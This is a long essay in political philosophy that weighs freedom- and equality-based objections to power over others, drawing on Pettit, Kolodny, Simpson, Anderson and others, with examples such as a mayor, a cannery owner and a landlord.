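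A comparison with a second town gives better evidence. Its residents voted years ago to let the mayor order evacuations, and the council can dismiss her if she misuses this power. When the same flood comes, she saves as many lives as the first mayor did. Yet people in the first town seem to have a complaint that people in the second do not. If saving lives had removed the objection to the first mayor's power, the vote and the council's right to dismiss the mayor would make no difference to whether residents had a complaint. A consequentialist will say that they make a difference because they prevent abuse next time. That is surely one reason to have them, but it concerns future floods, and the first town's residents are complaining about this one.

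Lazar's reason for thinking cost–benefit analysis is not enough applies especially where people disagree about what counts as a benefit. Suppose the first mayor has enough sandbags to protect either the hospital or the old harbour, and she chooses the hospital. Some residents would have chosen the harbour, where they keep their boats. She may well be right, and they may come to agree with her, but they had no say in what happened to their town.

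## The objection from freedom: living at another's discretion

The mayor decided her town's fate at her own discretion for only one night, but other people live at someone's discretion for years. Republican philosophers, named after the Roman republic and not any modern party, think this makes people unfree even if nobody ever interferes with them. Their standard example is a slave with a kindly master who lets him choose his own work, go to town when he likes and tell her she is wrong about politics. She has never stopped him from doing anything and has no wish to, but the law would let her lock him in the cellar whenever she chose.

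Someone who thinks of freedom as non-interference will think this slave is largely free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* defines negative liberty as "the absence of obstacles, barriers or constraints", and he meets hardly any. *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty* (Garnett 2022) attributes a very spare version of this view to the philosophers Hillel Steiner, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who hold that a person's freedom depends on the range of bodily movements that nothing physically prevents her from making. They can still condemn slavery, because the law that empowers the kindly master also empowers all the cruel ones, but they cannot easily say that this slave, today, is much less free than his neighbours.

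Republicans think the slave is not free at all. The philosopher Philip Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces the idea to Rome, where *dominatio* meant a slave's dependence on the will of his *dominus*, or master. A free Roman could, ideally, make the ordinary choices of life whatever other people wanted him to do, while a slave could make them only as long as his master was willing. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, quotes Pettit's image of a building with open doors, where the people inside are free only if there is also "no doorkeeper who can close a door" with little difficulty or penalty.

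### Pettit's account of domination

Pettit's definition has three conditions. One person dominates another to the extent that

1. she is able to interfere with him,
2. she can do so on an arbitrary basis, and
3. the interference would affect choices that are otherwise open to him.

In Pettit's sense, someone interferes with a choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one (usually by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Because of the third condition, domination can cover only part of a person's life. An employer who could sack a worker for his opinions about the government dominates him when he talks politics, but probably not when he decides what to have for dinner. Pettit thinks domination becomes clearly objectionable when it reaches the basic liberties, which are the choices that matter for living well in a given society,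 such as speaking, moving house and making contracts.

The second condition has caused the most trouble, because Pettit has explained it in two ways. Sparrow (2023) quotes the 1997 version in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, which uses Pettit's theory to argue that even a benevolent superintelligence would dominate humanity. On that version, a power is arbitrary if nothing forces its holder to track the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. Simpson (2017) points out in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that Pettit later replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled". On the later version, a power dominates a person unless its holder can use it only on terms that person imposes.

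Suppose Leo has been ill and a court puts a trustee in charge of his savings. An auditor reads every decision and will replace the trustee at once if he goes against Leo's interests as Leo sees them. Leo cannot instruct the trustee, complain to the auditor or end the arrangement. On the 1997 reading, the trustee does not dominate Leo, because the auditor forces the trustee to track Leo's interests, but on the later reading he does, because Leo controls neither the trustee nor the auditor.

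Control also explains how someone can interfere with a person without dominating them. In an example that Simpson takes from Pettit, a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes her promise not to return it until 24 hours after he asks. When he asks for the key and she refuses to return it that night, she interferes with his choice, but on terms he set. If she kept the key without any such agreement, she would dominate him, even if she did so out of concern for his health.

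The later reading fits the slave better. If an inspector forced masters to serve their slaves' interests, the slaves would be much better off, but it would be odd to call them free when they had no say over the master or the inspector. But the later reading can demand too much. A tenant with a right to go to a tribunal does not control the tribunal, and she had little influence over the law that set it up. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, report that some republicans require the person herself to exercise control, directly or indirectly, while others accept control by legal limits or by people who make common cause with her.

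On either reading, Pettit wants "arbitrary" to be descriptive. He distinguishes an arbitrary power to interfere, meaning an unchecked one, from a power to interfere arbitrarily, which sounds like a power to interfere wrongly. The kindly master has an unchecked power even if she would only ever use it well. Republicans can then say who dominates whom without first deciding who is in the right.

One way to check a power is to let people contest its use. In a passage that Sparrow quotes, Pettit suggests that a decision need not be arbitrary if those it affects can "more or less effectively contest" it. An employee can do this if she has a right of appeal, and a citizen can do it in the courts, in the newspapers or on the street. No citizen can have a veto over everything the state does, so Pettit proposes a "tough-luck test". If the government decides to build a prison behind a man's house,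 he should have good reason to think that he was unlucky, and that a properly working system would have reached the same decision even if no official wished him ill.

Complete protection is impossible, so Pettit also has to say how much is enough. By his "eyeball test", people have enough if they can look one another in the eye without any good reason for fear or deference that comes from the other's power to interfere. The test is about reasons rather than feelings, so a brave slave who stares his master down may still fail it, and a shy citizen who blushes at everyone may pass. Lovett and Pettit say that deferring to someone because she has the deciding vote on a pay rise does not count as a failure. An employee who flatters his manager to get a rise can therefore pass the test, while one who flatters her to keep his job fails it, though the difference may seem small to someone who has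 gone five years without a rise.

### Carter and Kramer on probability

Carter and Kramer think the slave's case gives no reason to adopt a new definition of freedom. As *Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom* explains, they hold that a person's present overall negative freedom depends partly on how likely others are to interfere with her later. Kindly masters sometimes change their minds, run into debt, or die and leave their slaves to an heir. If there is a real chance of any of this, the slave already has less negative freedom than he seems to, but if there is no chance of it, Carter and Kramer hold that he is not unfree in this respect.

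A defender of this view can add that the slave may lack combinations of options even if he has each option separately. Perhaps he can insult his master on Friday or go to town on Saturday, but not both. Someone who must avoid displeasing a person with power over him has fewer such combinations, and a theorist of negative freedom can count each missing combination as a loss of freedom.

Carter (2008) makes clear in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?* that the two critics were disputing what freedom means, whatever the merits of republican policies. Kramer's best-known example is a gentle giant who could overpower a whole community but lives alone, foraging and meditating. According to Simpson, Kramer says that the giant dominates the community's members without making them less free. Carter likewise starts *Social Power and Negative Freedom* from the thought that some kinds of social power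 greatly reduce the freedom of the person subject to them, while others leave it completely intact.

Pettit first answers that if freedom were just a low probability of interference, a slave could make himself freer by charming his master. Pettit finds this absurd, and Simpson quotes him as saying that nobody can become free by "cozying up to the powerful and keeping them sweet". Carter could reply that a slave who must be charming every evening has lost the option of being both rude and safe. This is a good reply about a slave who has to work at charming his master, but it does not help with one whom the master happens to adore, since he is safe without any effort.

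Republicans also deny that they ignore probability. Lovett and Pettit want protection to make interference unlikely in every situation in which a powerful person might want to interfere, however unlikely that situation is. The chance of interference is the product of two other chances:

P(interference) = P(someone wants to interfere) × P(he succeeds, if he wants to)

Suppose the kindly master has one chance in a thousand of turning against her slave this year, and nothing would stop her if she did. A citizen down the road has a spiteful neighbour, who has one chance in ten of wanting to lock him up. But the citizen has a strong door and the police are nearby, so the neighbour would succeed only one time in a hundred. Then:

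slave: 0.001 × 1 = 0.001

citizen: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

The slave and the citizen face the same risk, so if nothing else differs, Carter and Kramer should say they are equally free. Republicans see a difference because the slave cannot quarrel with his master as safely as the citizen can quarrel with his neighbour. Pettit calls the worry about overall risk "probability-based" and says the slave also has a "power-based" worry, which remains however small the risk becomes.

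These figures show that republicans are describing something real that the overall risk does not measure, but not that it is freedom. Goldwater reports that Carter and Kramer concede that the slave's likelihood of suffering interference is contingent on their account, and that Pettit thinks no such account can adequately explain why the slave is unfree. Simpson suspects that the dispute is a stand-off over words. People who hear "She will not interfere, but she could" tend to side with Pettit, and those who hear "She could interfere, but she will not" with his critics.

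Pettit's definition has the awkward result that a man imprisoned under laws he and his fellow citizens properly control may have lost no freedom, because on that definition controlled interference does not make people unfree. Simpson regards Pettit's statement that prison need not take away freedom as the most compelling evidence that republicans have misdescribed freedom. Pettit can say that the prisoner is not at anybody's mercy, which may be true and important, but most people would also want to call him unfree.

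### Simpson's four trios

Simpson's main objection is that nobody could ever be free in Pettit's sense. Imagine five equally strong neighbours at the far end of a valley. No one could overpower another alone, and neither could two, but any three could overpower one. Eve, who is one of them, has four neighbours, and the number of ways to choose three people from four is:

4! / (3! × 1!) = 4

Eve therefore faces four trios of neighbours, each of which could break into her house and tie her up. The remaining neighbour could not save her, since he and Eve would be two against three. Everyone else in the valley is in the same position. The number of trios rises quickly as more people move in. In a street of fifty, each resident would face 18,424.

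Pettit says that the kindly master dominates her slave even though she does not want to hurt him, because nothing outside her own will restrains her. Simpson calls this demand for outside restraint the Externally Controlled Will Requirement. He sees no reason why it should apply to one master but not to Eve's three neighbours, who do not want to hurt her either.

Pettit could answer that domination needs a single will. Simpson considers a test, suggested by Kolodny, on which an agent dominates someone if changing what that agent wants, while everyone else's wants stay the same, would lead to interference. If all four neighbours are friendly, changing one neighbour's mind would not lead to an attack, so no one dominates Eve. If two of them already want to attack her, either of the other two could bring the attack about by joining in. The test then has the curious result that the two friendly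 neighbours dominate her and the hostile ones do not.

Simpson thinks the test misses powers that people have only together. Three officials who must turn their keys at the same moment to launch a nuclear missile have the power to launch it, though none of them has it alone. Holidaymakers who could form a chain to reach a drowning swimmer have the power to rescue the swimmer, even if they haven't yet linked arms. He therefore adds a second test, based on what would happen if all the members of a group decided to act together. By this test, each of the four trios dominates Eve.

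Eve might ask the state for protection. But the state could also lock her up, so Pettit relies on the people to control it by voting, protesting and, as a last resort, revolting. No citizen can win a revolution alone. If the people have the power to resist the state before they have organized, then the trios also have the power to overpower Eve before they have organized. If neither group has power before organizing, the state dominates everyone. Simpson concludes that republican freedom is impossible either way.

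Simpson's most realistic example is a young Dalit man, from the group once called "untouchable", who draws water at a village well that the upper castes also use. He carries a knife and could fight off one attacker but not two. At first, an angry Brahmin is looking for someone to help attack him. Later, the villagers all come to reject caste, and he draws water without worrying about an attack. Only the villagers' convictions have changed, and by Pettit's standard that is not enough to make him free. Simpson concludes that the standard is wrong. He argues that everyone who lives among other people depends on their civic virtue, so a sensible account of freedom has to let some of the restraint come from people's own convictions.

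### Potential and capable teams

Lovett and Pettit reply that Simpson's trios mostly do not have the power he attributes to them. Their example is a woman who jogs through a park each evening. Many people live along her route, and any two of them could successfully attack her if they acted together. But even if two of them wanted to, they could not do it together until each knew that the other wanted to, each knew that the other knew, and they had a shared plan, such as a place to wait. In a healthy society, finding out whether someone else is willing is also dangerous, because a man who asks his neighbour to help him mug a jogger may well be reported to the police.

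Lovett and Pettit call a group a capable team if it meets the conditions about knowledge and planning and lacks only the wish to interfere. Other groups are potential teams, which might become capable but cannot yet dominate anyone. An African American who walked into a café full of white customers in the American South in the early twentieth century faced a capable team, even if everyone let him finish his coffee. The customers all knew that if one of them told him to leave, the rest would back that person up.

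Pettit now makes the same point by distinguishing what is possible *for* someone from what is merely possible. It is possible for the master, as she is today, to lock up her slave. Three people in the valley might one day form a gang, but until they do, no gang exists that can tie Eve up. Eve has reason to worry about gangs only to the extent that they are likely.

This works well for the park but less well for the valley, where five people who see each other every day could agree on a plan in a couple of minutes. Lovett and Pettit admit that a few masters might reach agreement so easily that their slave would have good reason to fear them. They say he would then fear what the masters might become, but they would not yet dominate him. That distinction seems unlikely to matter much to the slave. It is also uncomfortable that two would-be muggers may fail to dominate a jogger only because neither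 has heard about the other.

The reply about the state is more convincing. The people can resist a government because they have elections, courts, civic groups and memories of earlier protests, so everyone knows roughly what to do and can expect others to join in. They have no similar way to coordinate the persecution of one citizen picked at random, and the habits that bring them out against an abusive government will tend to turn them against a mob. Kolodny had objected that the people could always harm someone by ceasing to restrain the state. Pettit answers that a plan for doing something together does not include a plan for stopping. For example, drivers can jointly keep to the rules of the road without having any way to jointly decide to abandon them.

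Simpson may still be partly right about virtue. The police protect the jogger, but so does the fact that most people would be horrified if someone proposed an attack. Lovett and Pettit can call this an external check, because it restrains each would-be mugger from outside his own will. But if we consider all the residents together, much of the restraint comes from their own decency, as with the villagers at the well. Republican freedom therefore seems possible, though it probably depends more on other people's attitudes than Pettit's treatment of the kindly master suggests.

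### Kolodny: the wrong complaint

Kolodny thinks republicans have noticed a real wrong and misdescribed it. As Wilson (2024) summarizes his view in a review of *The Pecking Order* (Kolodny 2023), people under another's power are troubled by their subordination rather than by the other's capacity to interfere, which may be impossible to remove. On this view, the slave's complaint is that he ranks below his master. This is what Kolodny calls a claim against inferiority, and such claims concern equality more than freedom.

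In *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, Icardi (2025) sets out Kolodny's two main reasons for thinking that non-domination is too demanding. Any will can dominate, including that of a company or a crowd, and it can do so merely by being able to interfere, even if it never does. Subordination is narrower, since it holds only between individual people and depends on how they actually relate. The gentle giant on his hill subordinates no one, because he takes no part in the life below.

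The valley example supports Kolodny here. Eve faces four trios, and she could join three trios against any one of her neighbours. The same is true of everybody else, so nobody in the valley ranks above or below anyone. If they have a complaint, it is that they are not very safe, and it would be strange for each of them to complain of living like a slave.

Some republicans have narrowed their definition in response to such cases. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (2020), by the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke, asks whether an armed mugger in a park dominates the people he could shoot. As Icardi explains, Gädeke's answer depends on where his power comes from. He does not dominate his victim if he has merely caught someone alone and passers-by would stop him, because his power is then opportunistic, but a man who attacks a woman in a society whose sexist norms put men in a stronger position does dominate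 her, because his power has a robust basis. Eve's trios would not dominate her on this account, because nothing in the valley's structure favours them.

Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, welcomes this account but doubts that it is still about domination. He thinks Gädeke has described social hierarchy, and that her work confirms his view of domination as an "unstable amalgam" of concerns about hierarchy and about protection from invasion. Once we separate these, he sees nothing left for a third concern to explain.

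Kolodny also thinks non-domination covers too little. In an example that Icardi discusses, a boss tells an employee to wash the boss's car or lose his job. Kolodny counts something as interference only if it invades a person's body or property or leaves him with worse choices than he is entitled to. On this view, if the employee has no right to keep the job, the boss does not interfere, so his power to make such demands is not a power to dominate. Icardi answers that this is an ordinary threat, like a mugger's, since the employee could previously keep his job without washing any cars. Pettit's definition of interference supports her, because it includes attaching a penalty to an option, whether or not the employee had a right to avoid the penalty.

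Pettit's best case against Kolodny is the marriage in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, where law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit supposes that Torvald is full of goodwill and even regrets having this power. As Pettit reads Kolodny, greater power subordinates someone only if the stronger person exercises or endorses it, or the weaker one submits to it. On this view, a regretful Torvald and a defiant Nora could end her subordination without any change in the law, and Nora would be partly to blame for her position if she were not defiant.

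Mill's wife would be in the same situation as this Nora, and it seems wrong to say she had nothing to object to. Kolodny might answer that Victorian marriage law ranked wives below husbands, whatever Mill thought about it. He imagines a country that announces harsher punishments for assaults on white people than for assaults on Black people, although the two punishments deter equally well. Nobody gains any power from the difference, but he thinks it is still objectionable because it gives Black people a lower status. This answer would give Mill's wife a complaint against the law, though not obviously one about her husband's power.

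### A loss, a risk or another wrong

For most people who live under somebody's power, the dispute over how to define freedom makes little practical difference. They usually face some risk that the powerful person will interfere, and they usually give things up to reduce that risk. The employee who laughs at his manager's jokes and does not report the faulty machine has lost options he would otherwise have had. Carter can call this a loss of negative freedom and Pettit an effect of domination, but both have reason to want the employee to have a right of appeal.

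Some republicans also make risk central to their account. In *Being Free, Feeling Free*, Laborde (2024) takes the republican view to be that people are unfree if they are at risk of arbitrary interference. She argues, with qualifications, that members of racial and sexual minorities who live in fear of rogue police officers or harassers can be made unfree by believing that they are. Making risk central brings republicans closer to Carter and Kramer, but makes it harder to explain what is wrong when the risk is zero.

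Suppose Paula's landlord could evict her at will but never would under any circumstances. She runs no risk and has no need to be cautious around him, so Carter and Kramer should say that she is as free as Ruth, who has a tribunal to protect her. If the landlord takes no satisfaction in his position, Kolodny may not be able to say that he subordinates Paula either. Only Pettit can easily say that the landlord's power wrongs her, and he can say that it makes her less free only because he defines freedom as independence from another's will. Paula's life gives people who don't already accept that definition little reason to adopt it.

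Paula can still ask why her landlord should decide whether she keeps her home. The gentle giant's neighbours cannot ask quite the same question, because nobody gave him his strength and nobody could take it away, though they might reasonably want protection from it. Paula's landlord has his power because the law gives it to him, and a legislature could require him to give a tribunal a reason before evicting her. Whether or not the present law makes her less free, she can fairly ask the legislators to defend it.

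## The objection from equality: standing below another

Even if Paula is as free as Ruth, who has a tribunal to protect her, the law may still put Paula below her landlord. The objection from equality is to how Paula and her landlord stand toward each other, and someone can make it without thinking that she has too little money or too small a flat.

Elizabeth Anderson (1999), in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, complained that academic writers treated equality as compensation for bad luck, such as being born without talent or with a gloomy temperament. On that view, people are equal if they have equal amounts of some good, such as income or welfare. Anderson looked instead at what egalitarian movements had fought against. Defenders of caste and of racial or sexual hierarchy ranked people by their supposed worth, and thought those at the top were entitled to make the others obey and to treat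 them with contempt. Their opponents wanted people to live as equals. For Anderson, this means that people recognize a duty to justify their actions to one another by principles the others can accept, and that nobody has to "bow and scrape" to get a hearing.

A Dalit merchant may be as rich as the Brahmin next door and still have to step off the path when the Brahmin walks by, so equal wealth does not give them equal standing. Anderson still thinks wealth matters, because people who own nothing may have to live at the mercy of those who own a great deal. Unlike Kolodny, she would not separate Paula's complaint about rank from a complaint about freedom, because she thinks living as equals is what makes people free.

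### What a hierarchy consists of

Wilson remarks that it is still difficult to say what social equality is after 25 years of work on it. Kolodny starts from inequality and asks what it is for one person to rank above another. He answers that she has more power, authority or regard, and that nothing about the situation softens the difference enough. Authority here roughly means having one's orders obeyed. Regard is favourable treatment from others, such as respect, courtesy and a willingness to serve one's interests. A duke who has lost his land and money may have no power over the villagers, but he still ranks above them if they all stand up when he comes in.

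This kind of ranking holds only between individual people, so a worker can be inferior to the woman who runs a company but not to the company itself. Icardi explains that the two people must also interact or at least belong to the same society.

One person can rank above another without having any power over him. Kolodny imagines a society where drivers often stop for white hitchhikers and never for Black ones. The white hitchhikers have no power over the Black hitchhikers, and the drivers do not seem to interfere with anyone's choices by driving past. But white people can get a lift and Black people cannot. Kolodny calls this having greater power "in comparison with" someone, and he thinks caste is the extreme case. Someone of low caste has a whole group of superiors, rather than a particular one as a slave does. The objection from equality therefore concerns who has the power to do what,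 as well as who has power over others.

### The ideal state

Kolodny thinks political philosophers mostly work with two kinds of claim that people have on one another. A claim to improvement is a claim that others make one's situation better, if this would not burden them too much. A claim against invasion is a claim that others keep off one's body and perhaps one's property. He argues that these leave out a third kind, the claim against inferiority, which is a claim not to be set below another person in a social hierarchy.

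His method is to take a belief that most people share, such as that corruption is wrong, and to show that the first two kinds of claim cannot fully explain it. He then conjectures that claims against inferiority can. The belief he discusses at greatest length is that a state must justify itself to the people it governs.

Suppose a state does everything people could reasonably ask of it to improve their lives. It taxes them fairly, and its hospitals are excellent. Many people would still think that it needs some special justification for ruling them, so their complaint about being ruled cannot be that the state has failed to improve their lives.

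Most philosophers would say that the complaint is about force, because the state threatens to lock people up. *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?* (Sharp 2023) gives Kolodny's two reasons for rejecting this. First, an ideal state would use force mainly to defend people's rights, which can be justified without anything as elaborate as a theory of consent. Second, the demand for justification would remain even if the state used no force.

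Suppose a council of eight decides where an island's roads go, what its schools teach and which businesses may open. There are no police, and everyone complies because they always have. The council's decisions are fair and sensible, but an islander could still ask why those eight people decide and she does not. Kolodny thinks this is the real complaint against the state. In a line Sharp quotes, "the state is, when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". Its officials have vastly greater power and authority than everyone else, and nobody can get away from the state.

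This is an argument by elimination, so it fails if it leaves out a possible explanation. Sharp wonders in a footnote whether power, authority and regard could count as resources. The islander would then be asking for a larger share of a resource, as she might ask for a larger share of the fishing. But the ten households around the pond had equal shares of power, and Kolodny could say that each was still below the neighbour who could evict it. An account based on shares would miss this unless it also covered who could do what to whom, and then it would be hard to distinguish from Kolodny's.

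A consequentialist can instead reply that we cannot help thinking about what the council might do next year. If we could be certain that it would always decide well, perhaps the islander's question would seem idle. Kolodny's example requires a good deal of confidence in intuitions about a state that nobody has ever lived in.

### Tempering factors

Nearly everyone is sometimes under the greater power of another person, and mostly they have no objection. A driving examiner can fail a candidate, but he does not thereby become her master. Kolodny explains this by what he calls tempering factors, which make an inequality "count less, or not at all" as objectionable. In Kolodny's replies to his critics in 2025, he groups four of them together because they reduce the amount of inequality there is to complain about:

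- The inequality is episodic, meaning that it arises in a chance encounter and not in a lasting social structure.
- It holds only in a certain context. A flight attendant can order a passenger to sit down, but not once they are both in the car park.
- It has limited content. A teacher can tell a student to write an essay but not whom to marry.
- The person below can escape it at will, with little cost or difficulty.

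The book also includes a factor missing from his simplified list. An inequality may be less objectionable if the two people stand as equals in some other recognized relationship, as when one of two old friends becomes head of the other's department.

These factors do little to temper a state's power over people, which lasts for life, covers most activities and is hard to escape. Kolodny therefore adds further factors for offices and institutions. Impersonal Justification requires that a person's superior power serve reasons that are not personal to her, such as the public interest. Her power must serve those reasons at least as well as any alternative would, and better than any alternative without a similar inequality. Least Discretion requires that she have only as much freedom to decide as those reasons call for. A planning officer may have to judge whether an extension would block a neighbour's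 light, but he must not reject it because he dislikes the applicant.

Under Equal Influence, everyone subject to a power has as much opportunity as anyone else for informed and autonomous influence over its use. The planning officer still has more power than the applicant. But Kolodny thinks that if the voters control the council and the council controls the officer, the applicant is ultimately subject to the voters, among whom she has an equal say. Sharp doubts that real democracies have such a clear chain of command, since politicians also influence voters and people often disagree about who is really in charge.

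Even if the voters were in charge, choosing their rulers would not be enough. Sharp points out that bondsmen who elect their next master are still in bondage. He thinks Kolodny can agree, because Equal Influence works only together with other factors, and a master with unlimited discretion would fail Least Discretion even if he had been elected.

Kolodny's book did not make clear how the factors fit together, as he now concedes. Bistagnino (2025), in *Rescuing Democratic Representation From Equal Influence*, asks why Equal Influence is needed if Impersonal Justification is enough to make power legitimate. A benevolent government of experts might then be acceptable without elections. Kolodny now proposes two thresholds. Once an inequality of power or authority passes the first, people have a complaint unless it meets Impersonal Justification and Least Discretion. If it also passes the second,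 it must meet Equal Influence as well. He suggests that professors and flight attendants are between the two thresholds, and that at least the higher levels of the state are above both.

### A surgeon and a cannery owner

Suppose a surgeon in a public hospital is about to remove a patient's diseased kidney. In a remote town, a woman owns and runs a cannery, which is the only employer for many miles, and the law lets her dismiss a worker for any reason. Kolodny's factors apply to the two cases roughly as follows:

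| | Surgeon and patient | Cannery owner and worker |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic | Nearly, since they may never meet again, but the hospital is permanent | No, it lasts for years |
| Limited context | Yes, the hospital | Partly, but a dismissed worker loses his income at home too |
| Limited content | Yes, the operation he agreed to | On paper, but she can use the threat of dismissal to get more |
| Easy escape | Not under anaesthetic, and refusing surgery may be dangerous | No, he would have to leave town |
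| Equals elsewhere | Yes, as fellow citizens | Yes, as fellow citizens, but half the town works for her |
| Impersonal Justification | Yes | Doubtful |
| Least Discretion | Yes, if she decides on medical grounds | No |
| Equal Influence | Only through laws on health care | Only through laws on employment |

While the patient is unconscious, the surgeon has far more power over him than the owner ever has over her worker. He probably has no complaint about this, because the surgeon's power lasts a few hours and covers one procedure, and he can't have the operation without it. So the degree of power is probably not all that matters. The surgeon's power still seems great enough to pass Kolodny's first threshold. If she chooses a riskier technique because she wants to publish a paper about it, the patient has a complaint even if he recovers perfectly.

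The owner would struggle to satisfy Impersonal Justification. Getting rich from the cannery gives her a reason to run it, but not an impersonal one. She could say that the town needs the cannery and that a cannery needs someone in charge. However, if a workers' cooperative could run it equally well without a similar inequality, her power would fail the test. Many ordinary businesses might not meet this demanding standard.

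At least two different changes would improve the worker's position. A second cannery could open across the road, offering the same wages and terms. His working day might not change, but he could now leave the first owner without leaving town. Or the law could require the owner to give a good reason for any dismissal and let a tribunal check it. This would reduce her discretion, though he would still have nowhere else to work. Kolodny can explain why both changes answer part of the same complaint. A consequentialist would also welcome them, because an owner who might lose her workers or face a tribunal is likely to treat them better.

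Kolodny's thresholds do not settle whether the workers are also entitled to a say in how the owner runs the cannery. She could empty the town by closing the cannery, which is more than most politicians could do. If that puts her above the second threshold, a tribunal is not enough, and the workers should perhaps have votes on the board. Valliere (2025), in *Hierarchy and Anarchy*, argues that the tempering factors cannot justify the capitalist firm at all. On this view, the factors apply to particular offices, such as owner or manager, and do not answer people's collective complaint against capitalism as a whole.

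Icardi raises a related problem about people with no particular superior. Suppose a woman in the town has no job. The cannery owner gives her no orders and cannot dismiss her, yet she seems to be near the bottom of the town's hierarchy. Kolodny's idea of greater power in comparison with someone is meant to cover such cases. It works well for the hitchhikers but less clearly for the unemployed woman, because the cannery workers are better off than she is but have hardly more power over anyone.

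Icardi also worries that the tempering factors might excuse too much. If the owner offers this woman a job with terrible pay and conditions, they interact only once, the owner can demand nothing else from her, and in principle she can refuse. Kolodny has a good answer, since an inequality counts as escapable only if a person can escape it while giving up little, and she could lose a great deal by refusing the only job in town.

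### Whether the list hangs together

So many factors, applied to three kinds of inequality, can look like a list of whatever makes people feel better about hierarchy. Wilson does not mind this, because he thinks people have several concerns about equality, but he expects others to want something simpler. Sharp asks why being under someone's power and receiving less courtesy than others belong in the same category, and why the same factors should answer complaints about both.

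The 2025 regrouping is a partial answer, since each factor weakens some part of the original complaint. Factors such as easy escape reduce how far one person stands below another. Impersonal Justification and Least Discretion require an official to decide only as the reasons for her office require, which makes being under her power less like being under another person's power. Equal Influence restores equality at a higher level.

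This works better for power and authority than for regard. Kolodny states Impersonal Justification and Least Discretion only for power and authority, and it is not obvious how they would help a man whose neighbours despise his caste. Sharp's question about why power and regard belong together is still largely unanswered.

Dropping one of the two would unify the theory. According to an abstract on PhilPeople, the philosopher Jake Zuehl argued in 2024 that all hierarchy consists in unequal respect, and that only one kind of unequal respect, which he calls consideration, is objectionable. Icardi gives more weight to power. She doubts that it matters much if workers have a low opinion of their employer, and thinks that even in racial and sexual discrimination, a large part of the problem is that some people have more power than others.

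If Zuehl is right, the cannery owner's power is not in itself an offence against equality. The offence depends on whether she, the law or the town gives the workers' interests less weight than other people's. An owner who weighed everyone's interests equally might then leave her workers with no complaint about their standing, even if she could dismiss them all tomorrow. People who think Mill's wife had a complaint against his power, and not only against the way the law ranked her, will find this hard to accept. But Kolodny's hitchhikers, and his example of a country with harsher penalties for assaulting white people, suggest that it would also be a mistake to leave regard out of an account of equality.

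### Equal relations and the absence of inferiority

Kolodny's claims are negative, in that they require only that nobody be set below anyone else. Other philosophers start from the positive value of certain relationships. In *Power and Equality*, Viehoff describes a family of arguments that people should have equal political power because it is an essential part of relationships that are valuable in themselves. Friendship is a natural model. A friendship would suffer if one friend made all the decisions, and perhaps something similar is true of citizens.

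Kolodny denies that inequality matters only because it spoils a relationship of this kind. The cannery worker may have no wish or chance to be the owner's friend, but he can still object to being under her control. This seems to show that some objections to hierarchy do not depend on the value of equal relationships. Wilson accepts that, but thinks people may also have claims to equal relations.

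Wilson argues that because people are vulnerable to one another and have to plan ahead, they need not only to be free from subordination today but also to have some assurance that nobody will try to subordinate them later. They get that assurance from a history of being treated with courtesy and concern. Suppose the second cannery has opened and the tribunal is running, so the first owner can no longer do much to anybody, but she still walks past her workers in the street without a word. On Wilson's view, this is more than a trivial slight because it gives the workers reason to wonder how she would behave if the other cannery closed.

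Kolodny could agree with nearly all of this. He recognizes many reasons to value equal relations, but he regards such relations as a defence against hierarchy. Wilson replies that if people will always need this defence, they may owe one another the relationships that provide it, which would make those relationships more than a useful precaution. He grants that we must understand hierarchy before we can say what the assurance is about, but he does not think this makes the objection to hierarchy more important.

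The disagreement affects what we should ask of powerful people. If Kolodny is right, it could be enough to limit the owner's power and make sure the town does not treat her as a superior kind of person. Wilson would probably want her to take more active steps to earn the workers' trust.

### Inferiority without harm

A sceptic might say that hierarchies are bad only because they lead to oppression, restrict freedom and damage self-respect, so a hierarchy with none of these effects would not be bad. Sharp does not endorse this view, but he thinks Kolodny leaves room for it by not saying what interest a claim against inferiority protects. Claims to improvement, by contrast, rest on familiar interests, such as the interest in leading a flourishing life.

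One could answer that a complaint need not involve harm. If a stranger lets himself into a family's house while they are on holiday, sleeps on the sofa and leaves everything as he found it, most people would say he has wronged them, even if they never find out. Claims against invasion seem not to require harm, so claims against inferiority might not either. But the stranger crossed a boundary and Paula's landlord has not, so it takes a further argument to show that the landlord's position wrongs her.

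Kolodny calls the case for his view cumulative. Someone who denies that inferiority matters in its own right needs another explanation of why corruption and discrimination are wrong, why everyone should have an equal say in government, and why states need a special kind of justification. He doubts that anyone can reduce the objection to hierarchy to something more basic. Sharp finds the cumulative argument powerful but not conclusive, since a sceptic could give up some of these beliefs. Sharp also admits not knowing what a deeper justification would look like.

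Kolodny's argument is weaker against a consequentialist like Hare than against someone who has to invent a new explanation for each belief. Hare could explain every belief on the list by its usefulness, as he explained people's horror of slavery. An official who moves a cousin one place up a queue delays everyone else by only two minutes, but if nobody minded, officials would soon be selling places. If this explanation works for one belief, it may well work for the others, so a longer list does not help Kolodny much. He needs cases where people would still object after taking such effects into account, and the island council is meant to be one.

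Paula's landlord is a harder case for Kolodny than the council, which at least makes decisions that everyone has to follow. Most of Kolodny's tempering factors are absent from the landlord's power, since it has lasted for thirty years, Paula could escape it only by moving house, and he needs no reason to use it. On Kolodny's theory, several changes would therefore improve her position, including a tribunal like the one Ruth already has. But the tempering factors matter only if Paula is below her landlord to begin with, and on Pettit's reading of Kolodny she may not be.

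## When power over others is acceptable

Paula gains nothing from her landlord's freedom to evict her at will, but people are often glad that somebody has power over them. Amy Allen gives the example of a basketball coach, who can make her players run laps, tell them when to go to bed and bench them. Allen counts this as power over the players because it restricts their choices in ways that matter to them. But as Pansardi and Bindi note in *The new concepts of power?*, she does not regard all such power as domination. A good coach uses her power to make the players better.

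Chambers (2016) argues in *Transforming Power* that power over others is not inherently bad and that everything depends on how people use it. On this view, there is no objection to a good coach's power over players. Lazar would say there is an objection, but something answers or outweighs it.

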